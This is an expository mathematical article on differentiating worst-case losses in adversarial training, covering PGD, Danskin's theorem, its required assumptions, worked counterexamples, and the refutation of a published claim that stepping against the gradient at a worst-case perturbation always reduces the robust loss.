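# Differentiating worst-case losses in robust optimisation: Danskin's theorem and its limits

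## What is a worst-case loss, and why would one differentiate it?

Robust optimisation means choosing a decision by its worst outcome over a stated set of circumstances, rather than by its average outcome. In machine learning, the decision is a setting of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the circumstances are usually small changes to the model's input. Robust training tries to minimise the worst-case loss, which is the largest error score that any allowed change can produce. Neural network training uses derivatives of the loss to adjust the parameters, so robust training needs the derivative of a maximum, which does not always exist. Danskin's theorem, which came out of military operations research in the 1960s, describes what a maximum has in place of a gradient. Robust training relies on the theorem even in cases where it does not provide a gradient.

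Machine-learning interest in worst-case losses comes from adversarial examples, inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that a network misclassifies. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small image classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy. When they shifted the pixels of each test image slightly, choosing the direction of every shift from a single gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 6.4%. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs, so it does not penalise a model for misclassifying slightly altered versions of them.

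### The min-max problem

Take one input x with its correct label, and a model with parameters θ. A perturbation δ is a vector that one adds to x, and S is the set of perturbations the modeller allows. Write ℓ(θ,δ) for the loss on the perturbed input x+δ, a number close to zero when the model confidently gives the right label and larger the further it is from doing so. The worst-case loss, also known as the robust or adversarial loss, is

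f(θ) = the maximum of ℓ(θ,δ) over all δ in S.

The usual choice of S is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of all perturbations that change no coordinate by more than ε. For a picture with two pixels, this is a square with sides of length 2ε. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, it is a 784-dimensional cube with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check one by one. The choice of S is a modelling decision. Mądry and colleagues use the ℓ∞ ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and leave richer notions of similarity to later research. If f(θ) is small, the loss is small for every perturbation in S, but this guarantee does not cover a rotated image that lies outside S.

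Training minimises the average of f over the data. The maximum is inside the average, so each example has its own worst perturbation. A single example is enough for the questions about derivatives, and Mądry and colleagues also consider just one in their theoretical appendix.

This makes two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to attack the model by finding a perturbation with a high loss for the current θ. The outer problem is to choose θ so that even the best attack causes little loss. The order matters because the attacker moves second. For example, if ℓ(θ,δ) = (θ−δ)² and δ can be anything between 0 and 1, the attacker picks whichever endpoint is further from θ. The best choice is therefore θ = ½, where both endpoints give a loss of 0.25. If the attacker had to move first, we could set θ equal to δ and the loss would be zero.

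### One step of adversarial training

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so practitioners use a search. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name is a little unfortunate, since here it climbs). It starts from a random point of S and repeats the update

δ ← Π( δ + γ · sgn ∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ) ).

Here ∇_δ ℓ gives how fast the loss rises with each coordinate of δ, and sgn keeps only the signs. The attack's step size is γ, and the projection Π moves any point outside S to the nearest point in S. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each coordinate to between −ε and ε. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and 7 steps of size 2.

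The outer step then holds δ at whatever PGD found and moves the parameters:

θ ← θ − α ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ),

where α is the step size. This is ordinary training with perturbed inputs in place of the originals, and repeating the two steps over the data is adversarial training.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the correct label is the positive one. Let the loss be log(1 + exp(−θ·(x+δ))), with θ = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. Without any perturbation the loss is 0.371. The loss rises when the score θ·(x+δ) falls, so the attack should lower the first coordinate of δ and raise the second. Starting from (0.05, −0.02) with γ = 0.04, PGD moves to (0.01, 0.02), then (−0.03, 0.06), then (−0.07, 0.10). The fourth step would land on (−0.11, 0.14), but the projection brings it back to (−0.1, 0.1), the worst corner of the square, where the loss is f(θ) = 0.474. The gradient with respect to θ at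 this perturbation is about (−0.151, −0.113). A gradient descent step with α = 1 gives θ ≈ (2.151, −0.887) and reduces the worst-case loss to 0.439.

Here the search finds the true maximum because the model is linear. With a deep network, the thoroughness of the search matters a good deal. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR10 network against the one-step attack above, which moves every pixel by the full ε. The network classified 95.1% of one-step adversarial examples correctly, but 0.0% of those from PGD. The same architecture, trained against PGD, had 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. A weak inner search can therefore leave the worst-case loss high even when training appears to go very well.

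### Why the chain rule is not enough

The gradient of f is useful because it gives the slopes for all parameters together and takes roughly as much computation as one more pass through the network. Without derivatives, one could nudge each parameter in turn and rerun the attack to see whether the worst-case loss went up or down. For a network with a million parameters, that means about a million inner searches for a single update.

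But a gradient of what? The outer step above uses ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) with δ frozen, while the function one wants to lower is f, in which δ is not frozen. When θ changes, the worst perturbation may change with it. Write δ*(θ) for a perturbation that attains the maximum at θ, so that f(θ) = ℓ(θ, δ*(θ)). If δ* had a derivative, the chain rule would give two terms:

∇f(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ*) + (∂δ*/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ*).

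Adversarial training computes the first term and omits the second, which accounts for how the maximiser δ*(θ) changes with θ. For a deep network, δ*(θ) has no formula to differentiate, and it may not even be differentiable.

The two-input classifier shows this. Its worst perturbation has second coordinate +0.1 when θ₂ is negative and −0.1 when θ₂ is positive, so moving θ₂ from −0.001 to 0.001 makes the maximiser jump from one side of the square to the other. On either side of the jump δ* is constant, so the second term is zero and the frozen gradient is exact. At θ₂ = 0 the second coordinate of δ has no effect on the loss, so every point on one edge of the square attains the maximum. The chain rule does not apply there because δ* has no derivative.

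In a deep network, two quite different perturbations of the same image may have nearly equal losses, and a small parameter update can reverse their order. The value of f does not jump at the switch, since the two losses are equal there. But its slope can jump, producing a kink, because the two losses may change with θ at different rates. Danskin's theorem establishes when one may drop the second term, and what is left of a derivative when one may not.

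### The calculus terms

A gradient collects the rates at which a function changes along each coordinate. For h(θ₁,θ₂) = θ₁² + 3θ₂, the gradient at (1, 0) is (2, 3). The directional derivative is the rate at which the function changes when its argument starts to move in a given direction v:

h′(θ; v) = the limit of [h(θ + tv) − h(θ)] / t as t shrinks to 0 through positive values.

Where h has a gradient, the directional derivative is the inner product of v with the gradient, so in the direction (1, −1) the example has directional derivative 2 − 3 = −1. Restricting t to positive values allows a function to have a directional derivative in every direction at a point where it has no gradient.

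A descent direction is one in which the directional derivative is negative. So (1, −1) is a descent direction for h at (1, 0). Minus the gradient is another, with a rate of −(2² + 3²) = −13, and by the same calculation it is a descent direction at any point where a function has a nonzero gradient. A small enough step in a descent direction always decreases the function, but a long step can overshoot.

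A subgradient is a vector used in place of the gradient at a kink. For a worst-case loss, it is any element of the convex hull of the gradients ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) at the maximising perturbations. The convex hull of some vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Suppose S contains just two perturbations, one with loss −θ and the other with loss 3θ. The two losses are equal at θ = 0, where their gradients are −1 and 3. The convex hull of these gradients is the whole interval from −1 to 3, so −1, 0, 1.7 and 3 are all subgradients of the maximum there.

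Finally, a function is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. The function θ² has gradient 2θ, so it is smooth with L = 2. Going from 1 to 1.5, for example, raises the gradient by 1, which is twice the distance. The maximum of −θ and 3θ is not smooth. Its gradient goes from −1 to 3 between θ = −0.001 and θ = 0.001, so L would have to be at least 2,000, and closer points would require a still larger L. Both functions inside that maximum are straight lines, which are smooth with L = 0, so f can fail to be smooth even when ℓ is smooth for each separate δ.

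### Where the problem comes from

Abraham Wald brought the idea of minimising a maximum into statistics. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) defines a minimax solution as a decision rule that minimises the largest risk, or expected cost, over all the probability distributions that might have generated the data. Wald had outlined the approach in 1939 and connected it with von Neumann's theory of two-person games in 1945, casting Nature as the opponent. He granted that Nature hardly wishes to maximise anyone's risk, but thought it reasonable to act as if it did when its choice is unknown. In von Neumann's games, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice.

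In John Danskin's problems, the opponent sees the decision before responding to it. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, traces the subject to a question he met in about 1951 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties. One side distributes anti-missile defences among its cities, and the other observes the distribution before aiming its missiles. The defender wants to maximise the value that survives, knowing that the attacker will minimise it. Dantzig (1952), also at RAND, gave a procedure in *Algorithm for computing optimum distribution of local defense* for spreading defence units over several locations when the enemy will discover the assignment. Danskin also had in mind large weapons systems such as Minuteman and Polaris, which were too big to hide from an opponent.

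Adversarial training has the same structure apart from a change of sign, with θ as the defences and δ as the missiles. In a paper on the same theory, Danskin compared the first move to building defences "in concrete" long before the battle. He held that such problems are not games in the usual sense, and that handling them required "a new kind of derivative". The third chapter of his book is titled "The directional derivative".

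Half a century after the book, Mądry and colleagues brought these two strands together. They credit the min-max formulation to a tradition going back to Wald, and they cite Danskin's theorem to support stepping along the gradient at a worst-case perturbation. Their set-up has lasted. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) still uses their test sets, ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR10, with only the CIFAR10 ball rescaled. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), has a section on robust optimisation and attacks.

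We need a different derivative even with one parameter and one number to perturb. Let ℓ(θ,δ) = θδ, and let S be the interval from −1 to 1. The maximiser is δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when θ is negative. The worst-case loss is therefore f(θ) = |θ|, which has a kink at 0.

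## When does a maximum over perturbations have a gradient?

The worst-case loss |θ| has no gradient at 0, but it has a slope in each direction. Danskin's theorem gives these directional slopes for a wide class of worst-case losses, using only the θ-gradients of ℓ with the perturbation held fixed. Adversarial training uses the same kind of gradient. An exact test for whether f has a gradient follows from the theorem by a short argument.

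### Danskin's theorem

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- S is nonempty and compact. For a set of vectors, this means that S is bounded and includes its own boundary, as an ℓ∞ ball does.
- The loss ℓ(θ,δ) is continuous.
- For each δ, the loss has a gradient with respect to θ, and this gradient ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) is continuous in θ and δ jointly. A small change in both together changes the gradient only a little.

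Under these assumptions f has a directional derivative in every direction v, and

f′(θ; v) = the maximum of v · ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) over all δ in S*(θ).

The maximiser set S*(θ) contains all the perturbations that attain the maximum at θ. With each of these perturbations held fixed, the loss changes at some rate as θ starts to move along v. The formula gives the slope of f along v as the largest of these rates. A perturbation whose loss is even slightly below the maximum does not affect the slope.

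Published statements of the theorem differ in their assumptions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) has all three conditions, and Robey also requires continuity in δ. The version in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues omits that condition, and without it there may be no worst perturbation. For example, let S = [0, 1], with ℓ(θ,δ) = δ(1+θ) for δ < 1 and ℓ(θ,1) = θ. The θ-gradient is δ everywhere, which is continuous. But at θ = 0 the loss approaches 1 as δ approaches 1, then drops to 0 at δ = 1, so S*(0) is empty. The omission does little harm in practice, since a neural network's loss normally varies continuously with its input. Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, shows that upper semicontinuity in δ is enough. This weaker condition rules out sudden drops like the one above but allows sudden peaks.

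### The proof

Fix θ and v, and let q(t) = [f(θ+tv) − f(θ)] / t for t > 0. The proof establishes the same lower and upper bound on q(t) in the limit as t shrinks to 0.

For the lower bound, choose any worst perturbation δ̄ at θ and keep it. It may no longer be the worst one at θ+tv, so f(θ+tv) ≥ ℓ(θ+tv,δ̄), while f(θ) = ℓ(θ,δ̄). Hence

q(t) ≥ [ℓ(θ+tv,δ̄) − ℓ(θ,δ̄)] / t.

As t shrinks, the right-hand side tends to v·∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ̄). This is true for every δ̄ in S*(θ), so no limit of q(t) can be below the maximum in Danskin's formula.

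The upper bound has to allow for worst perturbations that change with the step. Take steps t₁, t₂, … that shrink to 0 and along which q approaches its largest possible limit, and let δₙ be a worst perturbation at θ+tₙv. Now f(θ+tₙv) = ℓ(θ+tₙv,δₙ), while f(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ,δₙ). Therefore

q(tₙ) ≤ [ℓ(θ+tₙv,δₙ) − ℓ(θ,δₙ)] / tₙ = v · ∇_θ ℓ(θ+sₙv, δₙ)

for some sₙ between 0 and tₙ, by the mean value theorem. Because S is compact, some subsequence of the δₙ converges to a perturbation δ̂ in S. Along that subsequence, joint continuity makes the right-hand side tend to v·∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ̂).

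We still have to check that δ̂ is a worst perturbation at θ. For any δ in S we have ℓ(θ+tₙv,δₙ) ≥ ℓ(θ+tₙv,δ), and taking limits gives ℓ(θ,δ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ,δ). So δ̂ belongs to S*(θ), and no limit of q(t) can exceed the maximum in the formula. The two bounds agree, which proves the theorem.

The proof does not differentiate the worst perturbation with respect to θ or assume that it varies continuously with θ, so the theorem can apply where the chain rule fails. The δₙ do not have to be exact maximisers either. Yu allows each one to fall short of the maximum by an amount that shrinks faster than tₙ. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) also proves a version with approximate maximisers, because the classical argument uses compactness to obtain a convergent subsequence but gives no procedure for finding one.

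### The exact condition for a gradient

The worst-case loss has a gradient at θ if and only if all the perturbations in S*(θ) have the same θ-gradient.

Suppose first that all the maximising perturbations give the same gradient g. Danskin's formula then reduces to f′(θ; v) = v·g for every v. Because f is also locally Lipschitz (near θ, it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved), these directional derivatives are enough to make g the gradient of f at θ.

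Now suppose that f has a gradient at θ. Reversing the direction then reverses the sign of the slope, so f′(θ; v) + f′(θ; −v) = 0. By Danskin's formula, this sum is the largest value of v·∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) over S*(θ) minus the smallest, so v·∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) is the same for all the worst perturbations. If two of them had different gradients g₁ and g₂, their values would differ in the direction v = g₁ − g₂, so the gradients must be equal. Where f has a kink, the same sum is the amount by which the slope along v jumps at the kink.

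If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum at θ, then f has a gradient there, ∇f(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ*). Adversarial training can therefore ignore the second term of the chain rule, which accounts for how δ* changes with θ. The worst perturbation is unique if, for example, ℓ is strongly concave in δ and S is convex. Mądry and colleagues explain the result by saying that f is locally the same as the loss at the worst perturbation. More exactly, the loss with δ fixed at δ* touches f from below. Suppose ℓ(θ,δ) = θδ − δ²/2 with δ between −1 and 1. For θ in the same interval, the worst perturbation is δ = θ, so f(θ) = θ²/2. Fixing δ at 0.5 gives the line 0.5θ − 0.125, which touches the parabola at θ = 0.5. Both have slope 0.5 there, but the line lies below the parabola on either side.

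The earlier example that gives |θ|, with ℓ(θ,δ) = θδ and S the interval from −1 to 1, satisfies all the hypotheses, since S is compact and both θδ and its θ-gradient δ are continuous. At θ = 0 the loss is zero whatever δ is. Every δ is therefore a maximiser, and the gradients at these maximisers fill the interval from −1 to 1. Danskin's formula gives

f′(0; v) = the maximum of vδ over δ between −1 and 1 = |v|.

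The slope is 1 in both directions, v = 1 and v = −1, attained at the perturbations δ = 1 and δ = −1 respectively. If the function had a gradient at the kink, these slopes would sum to 0, but they sum to 2. So the theorem applies at the kink and gives the correct slopes, but it does not give a gradient.

Robustness papers sometimes state the theorem without the condition that rules out ties. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says only that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the objective at the optimum. At θ = 0 in this example, that would make every number from −1 to 1 the gradient of f.

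However, ties don't always cause a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-unit network with loss ℓ(θ,δ) = max(θδ, 0)² on the same interval S. At θ = 0 every δ is again a maximiser, but the θ-gradient, 2δ·max(θδ, 0), is 0 for all of them, so f has gradient 0. Here f(θ) = θ², which is smooth. Something similar happens if an image classifier crops away the border before its first layer. The attacker can set the border pixels to anything in S without changing the loss, so there are infinitely many worst perturbations. They all have the same θ-gradient because no parameter multiplies a border pixel.

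### A linear classifier at a kink

We can see how the condition fails with the linear classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD. If w stands for its weights and the label y can be 1 or −1, its logistic loss is

ℓ(w,δ) = log(1 + exp(−y w·(x+δ))).

The loss rises as y w·δ falls. Within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the attacker does best by moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of y times its weight. This lowers y w·δ to −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. So

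f(w) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

Each weight contributes an absolute value, which has a kink at zero. Let x = (1, 0.05), y = 1, ε = 0.1 and w = (1, 0). The exponent is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and the worst-case loss is 0.341. The derivative of log(1+exp(u)) at u = −0.9 is 0.289. Per unit of w₂, the exponent changes at a rate of −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05 when w₂ is small and positive, and −0.05 − 0.1 = −0.15 when it is small and negative. Multiplying these rates by 0.289 gives the derivative of f in the second weight, which is about −0.043 from the left and +0.014 from the right.

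Danskin's formula should give the same numbers. At w = (1, 0) the attacker sets δ₁ = −0.1. The second weight is zero, so the loss is the same for every δ₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, and all of these values give worst perturbations. But the gradient with respect to w is −0.289 times the perturbed input (0.9, 0.05 + δ₂), so it depends on δ₂.

| Worst perturbation δ | Gradient of ℓ with respect to w |
|---|---|
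| (−0.1, −0.10) | (−0.260, 0.014) |
| (−0.1, −0.05) | (−0.260, 0) |
| (−0.1, 0) | (−0.260, −0.014) |
| (−0.1, 0.10) | (−0.260, −0.043) |

The largest rate in the direction (0, 1) is 0.014, at δ₂ = −0.1. The largest rate in the direction (0, −1) is 0.043, at δ₂ = 0.1. The first matches the right derivative, and the second matches the left derivative with its sign reversed, because (0, −1) points towards smaller w₂. Both rates are positive, so the worst-case loss rises whether w₂ increases or decreases.

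### How the shape of S moves the kinks

Constraining δ to a different kind of ball changes only the term added to the exponent. An ℓ2 ball limits the length of δ, and an ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ1 ball, the attacker does best by changing only the input with the largest weight, by the full amount allowed.

| Perturbations | Term added to −y w·x | Where f has a kink |
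|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | ε times the sum of the absolute weights | wherever at least one weight is zero |
| ℓ2 ball | ε times the length of w | only where all weights are zero |
| ℓ1 ball | ε times the largest absolute weight | wherever two or more weights tie for the largest absolute value |

At w = (1, 0), the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attackers share a single best choice, δ = (−0.1, 0), and f has gradient (−0.260, −0.014). At w = (1, 1), the ℓ∞ loss is differentiable, but the ℓ1 loss has a kink because the attacker does equally well by perturbing either input alone or splitting the perturbation between them.

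Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, find the same pattern for linear regression with a squared loss. For ℓ1 perturbations, they place kinks wherever any two weights have equal absolute values. That is correct for two weights, but with weights (5, 1, 1) the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the first input, so the tie between the other two creates no kink. They also omit the kinks that occur where the model fits the data exactly, because the attacker can then do equal damage by pushing the prediction up or down.

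Xiao and colleagues also consider training against all three kinds of ball together, and conclude that the kinks of the combined loss are the union of the separate sets. This is right if training averages the three worst-case losses. But if it takes the largest of the three, the differentiability condition implies that a kink in one loss does not matter where another is strictly larger, and that new kinks can appear where two of the losses are equal.

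For each kind of ball, the kinks occupy no volume in the space of weights, as is true of every locally Lipschitz function by Rademacher's theorem. Weights drawn at random would almost surely miss the kinks, but training can move weights onto them. In the ℓ∞ example, f was lowest along the second coordinate exactly at the kink. The same happens for any input coordinate with |xᵢ| < ε, because −y wᵢxᵢ + ε|wᵢ| is smallest at wᵢ = 0 whatever the other weights are, so minimising f pulls wᵢ to the kink. Averaging over many training examples does not remove the kink, since every example has it at wᵢ = 0.

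### Convex losses and the convex hull

The logistic loss is convex in w for every fixed δ. For losses of this kind there is a stronger version of the theorem, which Dimitri Bertsekas extended in his 1971 doctoral thesis to convex losses that are not themselves differentiable. If ℓ is convex in θ for every δ, then f is convex too. Its subgradients in the sense of convex analysis are the vectors g that satisfy

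f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′.

If the gradient ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) is continuous, the set of all such g is the convex hull of the gradients at the perturbations in S*(θ). For the classifier at w = (1, 0), this is the segment of vectors (−0.260, s) with s between −0.043 and 0.014. For |θ| at θ = 0, it is the interval [−1, 1].

Let δ̄ be a worst perturbation at θ, and let g = ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ̄). Then f(θ′) ≥ ℓ(θ′,δ̄) ≥ ℓ(θ,δ̄) + g·(θ′ − θ) = f(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ). So one exact solution of the inner problem always yields a subgradient, and averages of subgradients satisfy the same inequality. Conversely, suppose a subgradient h lay outside the convex hull of the gradients at worst perturbations. A plane would separate h from the hull, so for some direction v the product v·h would be larger than v·∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) for every worst perturbation δ. Then v·h would exceed f′(θ; v), contradicting the subgradient inequality.

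*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this version to analyse robust training of a Gaussian model. The model's loss is not convex in the mean and covariance, so the analysis uses a different parameterisation. A deep network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. If the loss satisfies Danskin's hypotheses, the convex hull still gives f′(θ; v), which is the maximum of v·g over the hull as well as over the individual gradients. But without convexity, the inequality that bounds f from below even far from θ is not guaranteed.

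### What the envelope theorem adds

The envelope theorem in economics is a closely related result about how the best attainable value of a choice problem varies with a parameter. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, removed the usual conditions on the set of choices, so S can be any set here. If f has a gradient at θ, and δ̄ is a worst perturbation there at which ℓ also has a θ-gradient, then the two gradients are equal. This is because ℓ(θ′,δ̄) − f(θ′) is never positive and equals zero at θ′ = θ, so it has a maximum there and its gradient is zero.

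This theorem does not require compactness or continuity in δ, but it assumes that f is differentiable, which Yu remarks is usually hard to verify. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020) make the same assumption in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, where they extend the theorem to many parameters and apply it to generative adversarial networks. In these networks, a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the adversary, cannot tell from real data. Munk, Harvey and Wood also show that if f is differentiable and the maximiser δ*(θ) has a derivative, the second term in the chain rule must be zero, because the first term alone equals ∇f(θ).

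Yu credits an integral form of the result to Milgrom and Segal. Under mild conditions, integrating the frozen slopes v·∇_θ ℓ along a line gives the change in f, whichever worst perturbation is chosen at each point. As θ goes from −1 to 2, |θ| has slope −1 over a length of 1 and slope +1 over a length of 2, so the integral is 1, which equals |2| − |−1|. The choice of δ at θ = 0 doesn't change the integral because it affects only one point, but a training algorithm has to choose a gradient at its current point.

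### What fails without compactness

Let ℓ(θ,δ) = δ(θ − 1 + δ), let S contain every number from 0 up to but not including 1, and let f(θ) be the least upper bound of the loss over S. At θ = 0 the loss is δ(δ − 1), which is zero at δ = 0 and negative elsewhere in S. The only worst perturbation is therefore δ = 0, where the loss has gradient 0 in θ, so Danskin's formula would give f a gradient of 0. But for small positive θ the loss approaches θ as δ approaches 1, so f(θ) is the larger of 0 and θ, which has a kink at zero with a slope of 1 to the right. Adding δ = 1 to S makes it compact and makes the formula correct, since δ = 1 is a second worst perturbation at θ = 0, with gradient 1.

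Ordinary ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls are compact, but some forms of robust training search larger spaces. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) replaces the single worst perturbation with a worst probability distribution over perturbations. The set of allowed distributions may not be compact, so the paper adds an assumption that restricts the set before deriving a version of Danskin's formula. Yu instead replaces worst perturbations with sequences of perturbations whose losses approach the least upper bound. If the losses are also differentiable along v at a uniform rate and their slopes are bounded above, f′(θ; v) is the largest limiting slope over all such sequences. In the example, a sequence of δ approaching 1 gives the missing slope.

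### Discontinuous gradients and ReLU units

The gradient in θ has to be continuous in θ and δ together. Let S be the interval from 0 to 1, and let ℓ(θ,δ) = 2θ²δ/(θ²+δ²), with ℓ(0,0) = 0. This loss is continuous and, for each fixed δ, differentiable in θ. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0 and a gradient of 0, so the test above would find no kink. But for θ between −1 and 1, the maximum over δ is |θ|, attained at δ = |θ|, and this has a kink at θ = 0. The proof fails because the gradient at δ = |θ| is 1 or −1 for any nonzero θ in this range, but 0 at θ = 0.

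Many neural networks violate the hypothesis in a more basic way. A ReLU unit outputs max(u, 0), which has a kink at u = 0, so the loss may have no θ-gradient even for a fixed perturbation. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that these points have measure zero and that training will never encounter them. This would be a good argument if δ were random, but an attacker chooses the worst δ and may have a reason to choose exactly such a point.

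For example, let S be the interval from −1 to 1 and let

ℓ(θ,δ) = 2 − max(θ−δ, 0) − max(δ−θ, 0) = 2 − |θ−δ|.

This is the output of two ReLU units with outgoing weights of −1. For every θ strictly between −1 and 1, the unique worst perturbation is δ = θ, where both units are at their kinks. The worst-case loss f is constant at 2, so its slope is zero in both directions. With δ frozen at the maximiser, however, the loss falls at rate 1 in both directions, so Danskin's formula would give f a slope of −1 each way. The lower bound in the proof still holds, but the upper bound fails.

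Clarke (1975), in *Generalized gradients and applications*, proved a theorem for losses with kinks of their own, which Liang and colleagues restate for adversarial training. It uses a directional derivative that also looks at nearby starting points:

φ°(z; v) = the largest limit of [φ(z′ + tv) − φ(z′)] / t as z′ tends to z and t shrinks to 0.

The Clarke subdifferential ∂φ(z) is the set of vectors g with g·v ≤ φ°(z; v) for every v. Suppose S is compact, ℓ is upper semicontinuous in θ and δ jointly, and ℓ is locally Lipschitz and directionally differentiable in θ, with a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on δ. Suppose also that ∂_θ ℓ(θ,δ) is upper semicontinuous, so that limits of its elements remain elements, and that ℓ is Clarke regular in θ, which means that φ° agrees with the ordinary directional derivative. Then

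∂f(θ) = the convex hull of all the sets ∂_θ ℓ(θ,δ) with δ in S*(θ).

Regularity is the difficult condition for ReLU networks. The function |u| is regular at zero, but −|u| is not. Its ordinary slope at zero is −1 in both directions, while φ° is +1, because φ° also takes nearby starting points into account, and the function rises from a point slightly to one side towards zero. A ReLU with a negative outgoing weight produces such a downward kink, and trained networks have weights of both signs. In the example with loss 2 − |θ−δ|, the formula's right-hand side is the whole interval from −1 to 1, though f is constant and its Clarke subdifferential contains only 0.

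If S is finite, Danskin's formula holds for any losses that have directional derivatives, including those with ReLU kinks, as Yu notes. Suppose δ in the same example can take only multiples of 0.01. The worst-case loss is then a saw-tooth with slopes of 1 and −1, and the formula gives the correct slope at every θ. But the slope changes sign every 0.005 units of θ, so a training step of ordinary length would cross many teeth.

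## Does the gradient at one worst-case perturbation reduce the worst-case loss?

Where the worst-case loss f has a gradient, any exact worst-case perturbation yields it, and a small enough step of adversarial training reduces f. At a kink, the worst-case perturbations yield different gradients, and the search returns only one of them. The negative of that gradient may not be a descent direction for f, even when the gradient is nonzero and the search is exact, contrary to what Mądry and colleagues claimed.

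### The corollary and its proof

Let δ̄ be any worst-case perturbation at θ, and let g = ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ̄). Mądry and colleagues claim in Corollary A.2 of their appendix that if g is not zero, then −g is a descent direction for the worst-case loss f. Their main text attributes this claim to Danskin's theorem itself. Later papers repeated it, including *TEAM* (2020), which uses it to justify training on the adversarial examples that its own attack generates.

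The proof puts the direction v = g into Danskin's formula. Since δ̄ is one of the perturbations in S*(θ),

f′(θ; g) = the maximum of g · ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) over S*(θ) ≥ g · g = ‖g‖² > 0.

From this the proof concludes that the gradient gives a descent direction. But the inequality only shows that f rises along +g. It would follow that f falls along −g if reversing a direction always reversed the sign of the slope, which is true where f has a gradient and false at a kink. For −g itself, the formula gives

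f′(θ; −g) = the maximum of −g · ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) over S*(θ).

The perturbation δ̄ contributes −‖g‖² to this maximum, but another worst-case perturbation may contribute a larger value, even a positive one. So the argument in the proof, applied to −g, shows only that f′(θ; −g) ≥ −‖g‖². This lower bound limits how fast f can fall along −g, but proving that −g is a descent direction requires an upper bound below zero.

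A small step along −g does reduce the loss at δ̄, which is a weaker claim. Mądry and colleagues use a version of this claim for searches that stop at a local maximum. They restrict S to a region S′ in which that local maximum is the highest point, and argue that the step reduces the worst-case loss over S′. This is right if S′ is small enough to contain no ties, but the real attacker can choose perturbations outside S′.

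### The refutation

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* by showing that a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Co-author Volkan Cevher (2023) teaches the simplest counterexample in his EPFL course, *Mathematics of Data*. It uses the earlier example ℓ(θ,δ) = θδ, where f(θ) = |θ|, at θ = 0, where every δ gives the same loss. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and the corollary implies that −1 is a descent direction, but |θ| rises at rate 1 in that direction.

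No direction could reduce f at θ = 0, because that is already the minimum of |θ|. But an exception for minima would not be enough to save the corollary, since an example with two parameters shows that it can also fail at a point that is not a minimum.

Let S contain two perturbations, with losses θ·a and θ·b, where a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1). At θ = (0, 0) both losses are zero, so both perturbations are worst, with gradients a and b. (The losses can go negative, but adding a constant to both would change none of the slopes.) A step of size α can go three ways:

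| Step | Loss θ·a | Loss θ·b | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −αa = (−2α, −α) | −5α | α | α |
| −αb = (α, −α) | α | −2α | α |
| (0, −α) | −α | −α | −α |

For every positive α, stepping against either gradient raises f by α. Moving down the second axis lowers both losses, so the point is not a minimum.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* concedes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because practical attacks don't solve the inner problem exactly. That reason doesn't cover this case, where the inner solution is exact and the step still raises f.

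### Which steps reduce the loss

By Danskin's formula, v is a descent direction exactly when v · ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) is negative for every worst perturbation δ. So −g is a descent direction exactly when g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every worst perturbation, that is, makes an angle of less than 90° with each of these gradients. In the example, a·b = −2 + 1 = −1, so the angle between a and b is more than 90° and neither −a nor −b is a descent direction.

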